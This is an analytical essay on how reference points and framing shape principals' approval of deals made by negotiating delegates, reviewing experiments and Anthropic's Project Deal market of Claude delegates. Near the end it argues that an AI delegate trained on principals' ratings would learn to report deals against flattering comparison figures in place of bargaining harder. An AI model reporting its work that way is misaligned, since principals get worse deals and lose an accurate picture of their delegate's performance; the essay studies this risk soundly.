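In 1985, Neale and Bazerman published an experiment in which participants acted as management or union negotiators and bargained over five issues in a labour contract. They told half of the negotiators that any concession from their opening offer was a loss to the people they represented, and the other half that any improvement on the current contract was a gain. Negotiators given the loss wording conceded less and reached fewer agreements. Those given the gain wording considered the agreements fairer. All of them were bargaining for someone else, so the result suggests that the wording of a mandate can affect whether the principal gets a deal.

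The two halves compared offers with different things, an opening offer and an old contract. A second experiment from the same year, by Bazerman, Thomas Magliozzi and Neale, came closer to changing only the wording. Participants traded refrigerators in a simulated market. To explain the experiment, Neale and Bazerman give the example of a wholesaler negotiating an $8,000 sale. The buyer wants the wholesaler to pay $2,000 in expenses such as shipping and financing. The wholesaler can try to reduce expenses from $2,000 or to increase net profit from $6,000, and each dollar cut from expenses adds a dollar to profit.

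Negotiators trying to maximise profit made more concessions and completed significantly more sales than those trying to minimise expenses. Their total profit was therefore higher, although their average profit per sale was lower.

Prospect theory's steeper slope for losses gives people a reason to push towards a high target, and it could also make them bargain harder over expenses. With the 1992 parameters, cutting expenses from $2,000 to $1,500 is worth about 404 units to someone who counts every dollar of expense as a loss. Raising profit from $6,000 to $6,500 is worth only about 154 units to someone who counts profit as a gain. Neale and Bazerman instead stress risk, arguing that people who see an offer as a loss are more willing to refuse it and gamble on a better one.

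The better instruction for a principal depends on what happens if the talks fail. In an invented example, a delegate told to cut expenses earns $6,500 per sale but closes only 7 of 10 negotiations, while one told to raise profit earns $6,200 and closes 9 of 10. If a failed negotiation earns nothing, the first delegate averages $4,550 per negotiation and the second $5,580. But if the principal can always sell elsewhere for a profit of $6,000, the averages are $6,350 and $6,180, so the first, more stubborn delegate does better.

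Neale and Bazerman advise negotiators to describe their proposals to the other side as gains and to stress the risk of refusing. A delegate could use the same techniques on the principal, who also has to accept the deal.

### What the plaintiff has already lost

In a lawsuit, the reference point may be the plaintiff's position before the injury. Korobkin and Guthrie (1994), in *Psychological Barriers to Litigation Settlement*, tested whether framing affects settlement by asking participants to imagine that they had been in a car accident and had to accept an offer or go to trial. Participants whose losses were smaller than the offer were more willing to settle than those whose losses were larger.

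In an invented example of how this could work, two plaintiffs each have a settlement offer of $20,000 and an even chance of winning $30,000 or $10,000 at trial. The accident cost one of them $10,000 and the other $30,000, and each measures the result against their own loss. The values again come from the 1992 function.

| | Accident cost $10,000 | Accident cost $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Settle for $20,000 | gain of $10,000, worth +3,311 | loss of $10,000, worth −7,450 |
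| Go to trial | even chance of a $20,000 gain or nothing, worth +3,047 | even chance of a $20,000 loss or nothing, worth −6,856 |
| Preferred option | settle | go to trial |

By the same calculation, the first plaintiff would settle for as little as about $19,100 and the second would hold out for about $20,900, so their reference points matter only if the offer falls within that modest $1,800 range. In prospect theory, people also give an even chance less than its full weight. With the 1992 estimates of that tendency, the two limits move to about $17,500 and $21,800.

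As in the disease problem, loss aversion does not affect which option each plaintiff prefers. But these two plaintiffs differ in more than the wording of their cases. One is $20,000 poorer than the other, and if she has a $30,000 hospital bill, she may have good reason to gamble on the larger award.

A lawyer advising either plaintiff may see the offer differently, because data in Guthrie and Korobkin's *Psychology, Economics, and Settlement* suggest that lawyers judge such choices more in line with rational choice theory than non-lawyers do.

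### Mugs

The endowment effect concerns ownership, not wording. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published the best-known experiments on it in 1990. They gave coffee mugs to half of a group of students and let them trade with the other half. Because chance decided who got a mug, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands, but the students made between one and four trades in each of four rounds. When the same students traded tokens with an assigned cash value, the number of trades was about what theory predicted, so general confusion about how to trade seems an unlikely explanation.

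A later experiment separated the possible causes of the gap. Some participants received a mug and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Others named the most they would pay for one. A third group, the choosers, had no mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or that amount of money.

In the experiment Neale and Bazerman describe, the median value of the mug was $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.88 for buyers. Sellers and choosers both went home with either a mug or money, but only sellers started with the mug. Buyers valued the mug only slightly less than choosers did, so most of the gap between sellers and buyers came from reluctance to give up the mug and very little from reluctance to spend.

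This may not apply to professional traders or to interchangeable goods. Neale and Bazerman note that buyers tend to do better than sellers in experimental markets where the two sides have equal power. They suggest that when goods are interchangeable, sellers think of the money they will gain and buyers of the money they will lose, which makes buyers the tougher bargainers.

### What sellers and buyers think about

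Carmon and Ariely (2000), in *Focusing on the Forgone*, proposed that people focus most on what they would give up, which is the item for a seller and the money for a buyer. Selling and buying prices should therefore depend on different facts.

One test was a telephone survey of 93 Duke University students the day before Duke's basketball team played in the final stage of the national college championship. All had entered a lottery for the right to buy a ticket. The median student said they would pay at most $150 for a ticket but would not sell one for less than $1,500. The correlation between the two prices was only 0.03, so a student's buying price was almost no help in predicting their selling price.

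Carmon and Ariely also asked what it would cost to buy other things that gave as much pleasure as the tournament. The median answer was $1,500, the same as the median selling price. The answers had a correlation of 0.55 with selling prices but only 0.07 with buying prices. The table shows how strongly each of three other answers was related to each price, after controlling for the other two answers. The figures are standardised, and a figure near zero means almost no link.

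| Student's answer | Buying price | Selling price |
|---|---|---|
| Team's games watched on television that season | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Importance of attending the tournament | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Most they would pay for a flight if the tournament moved to California | 0.51 | 0.11 |

The students' explanations fit the same pattern. Sellers tended to say something like "this is a once in a lifetime opportunity", while buyers mentioned other uses for the money.

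In the flight question, students were willing to pay an average of about $287 (excluding the most extreme answers) to fly to the game and straight back. Surprisingly, adding this to what they would pay for a ticket more than doubled the total they would spend on the same game. They may have accepted the extra cost because a flight to California cost about $300 at the time.

These were imaginary sales of an unusual item, and a student with $200 in the bank cannot offer $1,500. Carmon and Ariely were more interested in what affects buying and selling prices than in excluding every such cause, and they ran three further studies to test this. In one, 472 students read about tickets with a list price of $10, $30 or $100. The list price clearly affected what students would pay but had almost no effect on what they would sell for. In another, 75 students priced nine tickets each as both buyers and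 sellers. The importance of the game and the expected heat in the stadium affected selling prices more, while the list price and a rebate affected buying prices more.

In the last study, 250 students waiting in line for tickets first thought about other uses for their money, the pleasures of the game, both, or neither. Thinking about money had a strong effect on selling prices. Thinking about the game was supposed to change buying prices, but that effect was weak, and the test statistic Carmon and Ariely report for it would not normally count as significant.

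People therefore do not simply take one private value and raise it when they sell. A principal buying a house may let the asking price influence the limit she gives her delegate, while one selling her childhood home may set a limit that depends on how she feels about leaving it.

### Flat owners facing a loss

Owners can also measure a sale against what they paid. In a 2001 article, David Genesove and Christopher Mayer studied the market for flats in downtown Boston during the 1990s, after prices had fallen. They compared owners who could expect to sell for less than they had paid with other owners of similar flats. Owners facing a loss set asking prices that were higher by 25% to 35% of the gap between the expected selling price and their original purchase price. They also sold for more, by 3% to 18% of the gap, but were much less likely to sell in any given period.

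An owner who paid $200,000 for a flat now expected to sell for $160,000 faces a $40,000 loss, so she would ask for $10,000 to $14,000 more than a neighbour who faces no loss. If she sold, she would get $1,200 to $7,200 more than the neighbour. But she would probably wait longer to sell, and would pay the mortgage and upkeep in the meantime.

Genesove and Mayer allowed for the size of owners' mortgages, since an owner who owes more than a flat is worth may be unable to accept a low price. Investors facing a loss also showed the effect on asking prices, but it was about twice as large for people who lived in their flats. Owners who paid too much are hard to distinguish from owners whose flats have attractions that the data miss, which is one reason the estimates are ranges.

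These owners were already trying to sell, so Kőszegi and Rabin's prediction that people who expect to trade show no endowment effect may hold for the flat itself. But the owners still seem to have felt the loss of money. Similarly, a principal who is ready to sell her car might refuse $9,000 because she paid $12,000 for it two years ago.

### Does the endowment effect survive better experiments and experienced traders?

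Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap between selling and buying prices might come from misunderstanding. In ordinary bargaining, a seller who reveals her true minimum usually gets a worse deal, so people learn to name a higher figure. This doesn't help in many experiments, because the experimenter draws a price at random and the seller sells at that price if it is at least as high as the minimum she named. A seller who values a mug at $5 but says $7 can't raise the price, and she misses the sale if the price drawn is $6. People who don't understand the rule may still overstate their minimum out of habit.

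Plott and Zeiler explained the rule carefully, gave participants paid practice and kept their answers anonymous. They found no gap between selling and buying prices for mugs under these conditions, but the gap returned when they used procedures closer to those of the 1990 experiments. Andrea Isoni, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden repeated the work in 2011 and again found no gap for mugs, but they did find one for lottery tickets under the same procedures.

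John List tested whether trading experience reduces the endowment effect. At a sports card show, he gave people one of two collectable items of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Without an endowment effect, about half should have agreed. In List's 2003 article, about 45% of professional dealers swapped, but only 23% of ordinary visitors did. About 47% of visitors who traded often swapped, compared with about 7% of those who traded rarely. List also reported follow-up evidence that trading itself reduces the effect, so the difference doesn't arise only because people who dislike giving things up avoid trading.

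Most principals resemble the inexperienced visitors. Few people sell more than a handful of houses or settle more than one lawsuit in their lives, and nobody trains them to state their true minimum. A property company that sells flats every week is closer to the dealers, although the Boston investors show that people who regularly deal in an asset may still be influenced by what they paid for it.

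### How large is loss aversion?

David Gal and Derek Rucker went further in 2018, arguing that the evidence does not support loss aversion as a general principle. They say that much of the supporting evidence, including the endowment effect, confuses losing something with changing something. Someone who keeps a mug is also avoiding a change, so reluctance to trade might reflect inertia. The Boston figures are harder to explain by inertia. Owners have to choose some asking price, and inertia alone gives them no reason to ask for more the further the market has fallen below their purchase price.

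In a 2024 meta-analysis of 607 estimates of loss aversion from 150 articles, Alexander Brown, Taisuke Imai, Ferdinand Vieider and Colin Camerer found an average of about 1.96, with a likely range of 1.8 to 2.1 for that average. This means people gave losses about twice the weight of equal gains, slightly less than the 2.25 in the 1992 paper. The individual estimates varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular person or choice. Lukasz Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Neil Stewart reanalysed data from a smaller group of studies of risky choices and estimated only about 1.3.

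The choice of loss weight matters for the car seller from the opening example, who sold for $9,000. Her equally weighted comparisons with four reference points total about −90 with a loss weight of 2.25, about −43 with 1.96, and about +60 with 1.3. The total changes sign at a weight of about 1.68, which lies between the estimates from the two meta-analyses. Whether she should be pleased or disappointed under prospect theory therefore depends on how strongly she herself weighs losses.

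The switch in choices between lives saved and lives lost is the most secure of these results. Studies with large samples have reproduced it at about half its original size, and it does not depend on loss aversion. Its main weakness as evidence about real deals is that the choices are hypothetical. Several laboratory experiments support the effect of cost and profit instructions on negotiators, but the participants were playing roles. The evidence that flat owners are reluctant to sell at a loss involves large sums of their own money, but it lacks random assignment. The endowment effect appears in many settings, but owning something does not always produce it. It is weakest where people trade often or clearly understand that overstating their minimum price can't help them.

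### The question behind the limit

A delegate usually learns the principal's reservation price by asking for it. Asking "What is the least you would sell for?" puts the principal in the position of the mug owner and makes her think about what she is giving up. It also sounds like the first move in a negotiation, so she may name a price above her true minimum. Asking "What is it worth to you?" is closer to what choosers and buyers are asked, and the answer is likely to be lower.

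Even the seller's identity can affect the most a person will pay, as an example that Neale and Bazerman take from Thaler shows. A friend offers to bring a beer to a person lying on a hot beach, but asks for the highest price the person would pay and will buy the beer only if it costs no more than that. Executives gave an average limit of $7.83 when the beer came from a fancy hotel and $4.10 when it came from a run-down grocery store. At a price of $5, the friend would buy the beer from the hotel but not from the grocery store, although the person would be drinking the same beer on the same beach.

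Suppose the car owner says she would sell for no less than $8,000, but says $7,000 when her delegate asks what the car is worth to her. The best offer is $7,600. Her delegate would refuse it based on the first answer and accept it based on the second. Which result she would endorse depends on why the two answers differ. If she added $1,000 because she expected haggling, refusing loses a sale she wanted. If she was thinking of the price she paid, she may agree on reflection that it should not count, because keeping the car will not bring that money back. But if she would miss the car more than she would value $7,600, then $8,000 is her real limit, and a delegate who followed the lower answer would sell a car she would rather keep.

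A delegate cannot learn the reason from either question alone, but one who asks both at least knows that an offer between $7,000 and $8,000 should go back to the owner before anyone accepts or refuses it.

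## How far can a reported comparison figure move approval of the same deal?

A delegate who reports that a car sold for $9,000 can't change the price but can choose which figure to put beside it. Galinsky and colleagues found that reminding negotiators of the lower bound made them more satisfied with deals they had already made. Experiments that give everyone the same offer and change only the comparison indicate how much that choice affects approval.

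### One offer, two questions

*Win-win in distributive negotiations* (Schaerer, Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2019) reports four such experiments. In the first, 444 MBA students imagined selling a three-bedroom flat. All had a target of $520,000 and a reservation price of $380,000, because another buyer had already offered that much. The researchers advised one group to focus on the target and another on the reservation price, and had both write briefly about what their figure meant for the negotiation. A third group received no advice. Everyone then learned that a new buyer was offering $450,000, halfway between the two figures.

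The students rated how happy, satisfied and pleased they were with the offer on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.74 for those advised to focus on the reservation price, 4.05 for those given no advice and 3.30 for those advised to focus on the target. The gap of 1.44 points between the two advised groups is about a quarter of the scale. Every student knew both figures, so the gap did not depend on hiding either one.

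In the other three experiments, the prompt was a question in the buyer's message. In one, 306 online participants sold a flat, with a wider range between the minimum they would accept ($320,000) and their target ($580,000). The buyer offered $450,000 and asked some sellers how this compared with their minimum, others how it compared with their target, and the rest nothing. Another experiment had 201 participants whose jobs involved sales and negotiation, including estate agents, car sellers and antique dealers. Their minimum and target were the same figures the MBA students had, but in pounds.

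In the last experiment, 603 online participants imagined selling a restaurant chain that an accountant had valued at $10.5 million, which was their target. A venture capital firm had already offered some sellers $4.5 million and others $9.5 million, and that earlier offer was the least they would accept. The buyer offered both groups $7.5 million. The table shows average satisfaction with the buyer's offer in all four experiments.

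| Sellers | Attended to minimum | No prompt | Attended to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students, flat | 4.74 | 4.05 | 3.30 |
| Online participants, flat | 5.37 | 4.91 | 4.16 |
| Salespeople, flat | 5.02 | not tested | 4.31 |
| Online participants, restaurants, $4.5 million alternative | 5.45 | 5.05 | 4.46 |
| Online participants, restaurants, $9.5 million alternative | 1.54 | 2.04 | 1.77 |

Among the online participants selling a flat, the question about the target lowered satisfaction by 0.75 points, while the question about the minimum raised it by 0.46. The MBA students and the restaurant sellers with the weak alternative showed a similar but smaller imbalance. A delegate who wants a satisfied principal may therefore gain more by not mentioning the target than by mentioning the minimum.

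The gap among the salespeople was 0.71 points, half the gap among the MBA students. Experience may have reduced the effect a little, but the MBA students had also received direct advice and written about it, while the salespeople only read a single question.

### From satisfaction to acceptance

Schaerer and colleagues also asked the online participants for the lowest price they would accept for the flat. The averages were $433,900 after the question about the minimum, $466,515 after no question and $484,899 after the question about the target. Only the first group's average was below the buyer's $450,000.

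If the answers in each group followed a bell curve, about 61% of the sellers who had thought about their minimum would have taken the offer, compared with 32% of those who got no question and 19% of those who had thought about their target. These shares are rough because people tend to name round figures. The salespeople showed the same pattern. Their lowest prices averaged £448,026 after the question about the minimum and £472,713 after the question about the target.

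The scenario set the online participants' minimum at $320,000, so even the lowest average was more than $100,000 above it. They probably took the question to mean what they would settle for in these particular talks. Thinking about the minimum moved that figure towards it (assimilation) and improved their opinion of the offer by contrast. Both effects made the offer easier to accept.

### When the seller has a better alternative

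The effect reversed for the restaurant sellers who already had a $9.5 million offer, because a minimum makes a deal look better only if the deal exceeds it. Asking these sellers about their minimum lowered their satisfaction with the $7.5 million offer from 2.04 to 1.54 and raised their average counteroffer from $9.82 million to $10.34 million.

Prospect theory does not fully predict the result. The offer was $2 million below these sellers' minimum and $3 million below their target, so the question about the target should have lowered ratings more. Ratings were similar after the two questions, but slightly lower after the one about the minimum. The $9.5 million minimum may have mattered more because the sellers could have gotten that amount.

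The alternative mattered much more than the questions. Among sellers who received no question, satisfaction was 5.05 with the weak alternative and 2.04 with the strong one, a difference of about three points. The questions moved satisfaction by at most about one point with either alternative.

Negotiators seldom use the minimum this way. Schaerer and colleagues examined 152 negotiations and found that only four of the 304 MBA students had mentioned the other side's minimum with their offer, and six had mentioned its target. When people in three further samples had to choose between the two, 69% to 89% preferred to mention the target. Many of the undergraduates in these samples said they did not want to offend the other person. Human delegates may therefore rarely compare a deal with the minimum in their reports unless they are rewarded for it.

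These prompts came from the researchers or from the buyer, who has an interest in a low price, whereas a principal may trust a report from her own delegate more. But she may also have weeks to think about the deal and other figures to consult. The participants were only imagining a sale, and they were rating an opening offer that they could still try to improve, so being satisfied with it was not the same as approving a deal. Their lowest acceptable price is closer to approval than their ratings are, but it was also a quick answer to a hypothetical question.

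### Why a price judged alone is easy to move

A principal usually sees one finished deal on its own. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, call this separate evaluation, as opposed to joint evaluation, in which a person sees several options together. They argue that people find some features of an option hard to judge separately, even when they know them exactly. For example, a traveller who learns that a hotel room in an unfamiliar country costs $50 a night knows the exact price but not whether it is a good one.

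In a test of this, 294 students rated a foreign university applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on her score on an exam the students had never heard of. Each student saw one score. Some knew nothing about how other people scored, some knew that the average was 1,250, and some knew that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400. The table shows their average ratings.

| What the students knew | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
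|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The best and worst scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who knew nothing about other scores rated all four about the same. Those who knew the average mostly sorted the scores into good and bad. Their ratings rose by 1.69 points from a score of 1,200 to 1,300, which crossed the average, but by only 0.44 from 1,300 to 1,400, which was not statistically reliable. Only the students who knew the best and worst scores rated each score reliably higher than the one below it.

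A principal whose report gives only one comparison figure is in much the same position as the students who knew only the average. If the car seller hears only that the price beat her minimum of $8,000, she may think almost as well of $8,600 as of $9,400, so the delegate could get little credit for the extra $800. If the report used her target of $10,000 instead, either price would look bad.

Car sellers usually know more about prices than these students knew about the exam. Hsee and colleagues cite an earlier finding that information about the range changed people's ratings only when they were rating unfamiliar things. A car dealer would presumably be harder to sway with a comparison figure than someone settling her first lawsuit.

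A delegate who reports a range can also choose how wide to make it. Hsee and colleagues expect the same difference to matter less when the range is wide. A seller who hears that similar cars sell for $7,000 to $12,000 may not mind getting $400 less than the typical price, but she may mind if she hears that they sell for $9,000 to $9,800.

People judging a single settlement may compare the two sides' shares because that is easier than deciding whether the sum is good. In a 1992 experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, participants played a homeowner in a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave the homeowner $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each $500. When participants saw both settlements together, 75% found the one with $600 for themselves more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split more highly. A delegate who mentions the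 other side's share could therefore turn the principal against a settlement that she would have picked from a list.

Telling people the range of values on the market can remove this kind of reversal. In another study, 202 students said what they would pay for two CD players, one that held 20 discs and one that held only 5 but had less distortion. Students who saw only one player offered an average of $256 for the larger one and $212 for the clearer one, while those who saw both offered $204 and $228. Other students, who also learned the best and worst distortion ratings on the market, offered more for the clearer player whether they saw one player or both.

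### Former prices and the pleasure of a bargain

Shops give people comparison figures all the time, in the form of crossed-out former prices and manufacturers' suggested prices. Thaler (1985), in *Mental Accounting and Consumer Choice*, explains why these figures might work. He divides the value of a purchase into two parts. Acquisition utility depends on what the thing is worth to the buyer compared with its price. Transaction utility depends only on how good the deal seems, which means how the price compares with a reference price that the buyer expects or considers fair. In simplified form, with v as the value function:

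total value = v(worth − price) + v(reference price − price)

Suppose a buyer pays $80 for something worth $100 to her. With the 1992 parameters, her $20 gain is worth about +14. If she thinks the normal price is $95, the bargain adds about 11, for a total of +25. If she thinks it is $65, the overcharge subtracts about 24, for a total of −10. She is $20 better off either way, but in the second case she feels she has lost. Thaler found a real example in a film review in a student newspaper. The reviewer's sister paid $185 a month for a room, presumably a fair price, and was unhappy to learn that the whole sublet cost $235 and her flatmate paid only $50.

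Thaler uses transaction utility to explain the beer on the beach, since people expect a fancy hotel to charge more than a run-down grocery store. He also suggests that a manufacturer's suggested price may really be a "suggested reference price" that makes the shop's lower price feel like a bargain. He expects such a price to work best for things people seldom buy and whose quality they cannot easily judge. Houses and legal settlements fit this description better than groceries.

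*Strengthening the Influence of Advertised Reference Prices* (2013) reviews earlier marketing research and reports that advertised reference prices influence sales, as well as what people consider a fair price, how much they expect to save and whether they intend to buy. Part of this evidence comes from *The effect of plausible and exaggerated reference prices on consumer perceptions* (Urbany, Bearden and Weilbaker, 1988), which studied both believable and inflated reference prices.

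*Contextual Influences on Perceptions of Merchant-Supplied Reference Prices* (Lichtenstein and Bearden, 1989) tested three levels of reference price. Higher levels kept raising people's estimates of the product's normal price, but their opinion of the purchase and their trust in the seller did not rise steadily. A delegate who reports an absurdly low first offer to make the final price look good might similarly lose the principal's trust.

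Schaerer and colleagues never varied the buyer's offer, so their ratings cannot be converted into dollars. Huang (2018), in *Transaction Utility and Consumer Choice*, measured the value of a price comparison in money. Participants in her laboratory experiments bought virtual products, so they could not take a high former price as a sign of quality. They gave up 37 to 57 cents of their earnings for each dollar of perceived discount, and 37 to 78 cents to avoid each dollar of perceived mark-up.

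*Framing Price Increase as Discount* tracked several product categories on Amazon over 13 months. Some sellers raised a product's price and introduced a higher list price at the same time, so that the increase looked like a discount. These sellers earned more on each item and also sold more items. According to the University of Florida (2022), more than a quarter of vacuum cleaners had carried such a false discount at some point, and their buyers paid 23% more on average than they would have paid a day earlier. A few days later, the price fell and the list price disappeared.

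The sellers chose when to do this, so other changes at the same time may explain some of the extra sales. Still, the shoppers were spending their own money, unlike the participants who imagined selling flats. Rules on price claims focus on whether the list price is genuine, and this tactic can work even when it is.

The economic analysis in *Discount pricing* gives two reasons why a fully rational buyer might respond to a former price. A high former price can be a sign of quality, and a large discount can mean that the buyer is unlikely to find a lower price elsewhere. A principal can likewise learn something from the market price of similar cars, but not from a reminder of her own minimum.

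### Estate agents and their clients

Estate agents have long been able to influence what their clients consider a good price. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, argue that agents gain by convincing clients to sell too cheaply and too quickly. An agent who personally keeps 1.5% of the sale price would earn $150 by holding out for another $10,000, which might take weeks. If she were selling her own home, she would keep nearly all of the $10,000.

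Levitt and Syverson found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than other homes with similar recorded features and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100, of which the agent in the example would receive about $167.

These figures do not include what agents tell their clients. Agents may look after their own homes better in ways not recorded in the data, or they may be able to wait longer than a client who has to move for a new job. But clients have to agree to a sale, so if agents' advice explains the gap, it must work by changing what clients will accept. In Australia, this practice is called conditioning. An agent wins the client with a high estimate and then passes on discouraging news, such as low offers and poor sales nearby, until the client will take less.

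Conditioning takes place before the sale, while the owner's expectations are still forming, so on Kőszegi and Rabin's account it can change the reference point itself. A flattering comparison in the final report comes too late to do that and can only direct the owner's attention. Conditioning may also cost the owner more, because it can lead her to accept a price she would otherwise have refused.

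### Four truthful reports of one sale

A delegate can truthfully report the $9,000 car sale against any of the seller's four reference points. The table shows the value function's figures, which count only the comparison, and a second measure of how the sale would feel. The second measure starts from the $9,000 the seller receives and adds or subtracts the comparison at Huang's rates, so the result is a price.

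| The delegate reports that the price is | Value function | Price the sale would feel like |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 above the first offer | +624 | $9,555 to $9,855 |
| $1,000 above her minimum | +436 | $9,370 to $9,570 |
| $400 below the price of similar cars | −439 | $8,688 to $8,852 |
| $1,000 below her target | −982 | $8,220 to $8,630 |

At Huang's rates, the choice between the most and least flattering reports is worth $925 to $1,635, or 10% to 18% of the price. Huang's participants were buying virtual products in a laboratory, so the rates may not hold for a seller with thousands of dollars at stake. The estimate also depends on the seller thinking only about the figure in front of her, and she may well remember her target without being told.

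Under the value function, a flattering comparison can make a lower price look better than a higher one. A price of $9,000 reported against the minimum has a value of +436, while a price of $9,900 reported against the target is $100 short and has a value of −129. If only the comparison counted, the seller would be happier with the $9,000 sale, even though it brings in $900 less.

But the value function leaves out outcome utility, so it would also rank a sale at $8,001 above one at $9,999. At Huang's rates, the $9,900 sale reported against the target feels to her like $9,822 to $9,863, which is better than the $9,000 sale reported against the minimum. If losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, she would prefer the $9,000 report only if each dollar of gain over a reference point pleased her at least as much as 73 cents in cash. Huang's highest estimate for a discount is 57 cents.

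Smaller differences in price are easier to hide. A sale compared with the target would have to bring in between $9,540 and $9,760 to please the seller as much as a $9,000 sale compared with her minimum. If one delegate sold the car for $9,400 and compared it with the target, and another sold it for $9,000 and compared it with the minimum, she would be more pleased with the second delegate, even though she received $400 less.

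The delegate may also have influenced the minimum by how they worded the question. If the delegate asked what the car was worth to the seller and wrote down $7,000, they can report a gain of $2,000 instead of $1,000, which raises the value from +436 to about +803.

Dividing a gain into parts helps a little more. Thaler asked 87 students who would be happier, someone who won $50 in one lottery and $25 in another or someone who won $75 in a single lottery. The person with two wins was chosen by 56 students and the person with one by 16, while 15 saw no difference. The preference reversed for bad news, with 66 of the students saying that two tax demands, for $100 and $50, would be more upsetting than one for $150.

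Diminishing sensitivity predicts both answers. Suppose the car buyer raised the offer from $7,500 to $8,500 and then to $9,000. Valued separately, the two increases are worth about 436 and 237, or 673 in total, while a single increase of $1,500 is worth about 624. A delegate could therefore describe each of the buyer's concessions separately and mention all the shortfalls in one sentence.

### When would a delegate gain more from the comparison than from the price?

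Suppose a delegate's reward depends on how much the principal approves of the deal, for example through ratings or repeat business. The delegate has a buyer at $9,000 and can either bargain for more or change the comparison in the report. None of these experiments gave a delegate that choice, so what follows is an inference from the figures above.

At Huang's rates, changing the comparison from the target to the minimum makes the sale feel worth $740 to $1,350 more. The change takes no effort and cannot drive the buyer away. If the delegate keeps the target as the comparison and persuades the buyer to add $200, the sale feels worth only $274 to $356 more, roughly a quarter to a third as much. That gain exceeds $200 because each added dollar counts once as money and again as a smaller shortfall.

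More generally, let S be the amount by which a change of comparison improves the feeling of the sale, D the number of dollars the delegate could still get from the buyer, and b the cost to the principal of each dollar of shortfall. The delegate gains more from the comparison when

S > (1 + b) × D

Under Huang's estimates, this holds if the buyer has less than about $540 to $760 left to give. The threshold would be higher if bargaining took time or risked the sale.

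A delegate can bargain hard and also report the deal against the minimum, but planning to use that flattering comparison gives the delegate less reason to keep bargaining. The value function is less steep for gains than for losses, so improving a deal that is already above the minimum raises approval by less.

Bargaining would be the better choice if the buyer could give much more or if the principal had a good alternative, as the restaurant sellers did with their $9.5 million offer. A flattering figure should also please a principal less if she gets her own valuation, since an independent appraisal weakened the effect of a friend's price in Novemsky and Schweitzer's study. A commission might help less than it seems to. If the estate agent in the earlier example expects a good review to bring her more than $150 in future business, she gains more by earning the review than by getting her client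 another $10,000.

An AI delegate trained on its principals' ratings would have the same incentive. Human negotiators mostly avoid mentioning the minimum because they find it rude, but training would reinforce whichever reports earned high ratings, even if nobody intended the system to learn the technique.

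## What do AI delegates tell their principals, and do principals notice a worse deal?

A flattering comparison helps a delegate only if the principal overlooks the worse price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) offers some evidence on whether people notice. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, set up a week-long market among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Each had $100 to spend, and a Claude model did all their bargaining.

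Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, the prices they had in mind and how their delegate should behave. The delegates then posted offers and haggled with one another in Slack, a workplace chat service. They never consulted the employees or asked them to approve a deal.

### A market with stronger and weaker delegates

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two versions, every delegate used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, and nobody knew which model they had. Employees exchanged goods for only one of the all-Opus versions, in which delegates struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

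Anthropic compared the models on the 161 items that sold in at least two versions. On average, the same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was selling and $2.45 less when Opus was buying, or about 13% and 12% of the $20.05 average price. People with Opus also completed about two more deals. One broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, sold for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

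Anthropic then showed the employees their results from all four versions and asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but chance could easily explain the difference.

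The employees also ranked their four sets of results from best to worst. Twenty-eight of them had been represented by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage, but the ranking is weak evidence for that. Seventeen out of 28 is 61%, and with so few people, the split would have to be at least 20 to 8 for a standard test to rule out chance. Even if 70% of all users preferred the stronger model's results, a sample of 28 would fall short of that split about half the time.

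The fairness ratings have a different weakness. Anthropic describes the ends of the scale only as unfair to one party and unfair to the other. If one end meant unfair to the seller and the other unfair to the buyer, a weak delegate's bad sales and bad purchases would pull the average in opposite directions and could cancel out.

The loss was also small for any one person. The real market had 186 deals among 69 people, or about 5.4 purchases or sales each. At roughly $2.60 per deal, the weaker model would have cost a person about $14 in total, not counting the deals it failed to make. And the employees were ranking bundles of different items, so someone might reasonably prefer overpaying for a book they wanted to getting a bargain on something they didn't. One employee's delegate bought him the exact snowboard he already owned, which would be a poor purchase even at a low price.

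Hsee and colleagues found that people judge unfamiliar features better when they can compare options, so seeing the results side by side should have made a bad price easier for the employees to spot. They still rated the two models' deals as equally fair. But they could also compare each price with the asking and minimum prices they had named in their interviews. A seller who got $38 for a bike with a minimum of, say, $30 could see the deal as fair without wondering what a better negotiator would have got.

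It is unknown whether anyone reasoned this way, because Anthropic did not vary the figure that people compared their deals with. The employees received plain results rather than a delegate's account of them, so the experiment shows that some people can be content with a worse deal even when nobody is trying to make it look good. The experiment did not test how much further a delegate could sway them by choosing the comparison. The employees were also volunteers rating their own employer's product, which may have made them generous.

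### Do people choose the help that earns them most?

A principal who can't tell good results from mediocre ones may also choose the wrong kind of help. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. In each game, the whole group had access to one kind of AI assistance. An Advisor suggested a move, a Coach commented on the player's own plan, and a Delegate made the move itself, which the player couldn't veto. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered all three.

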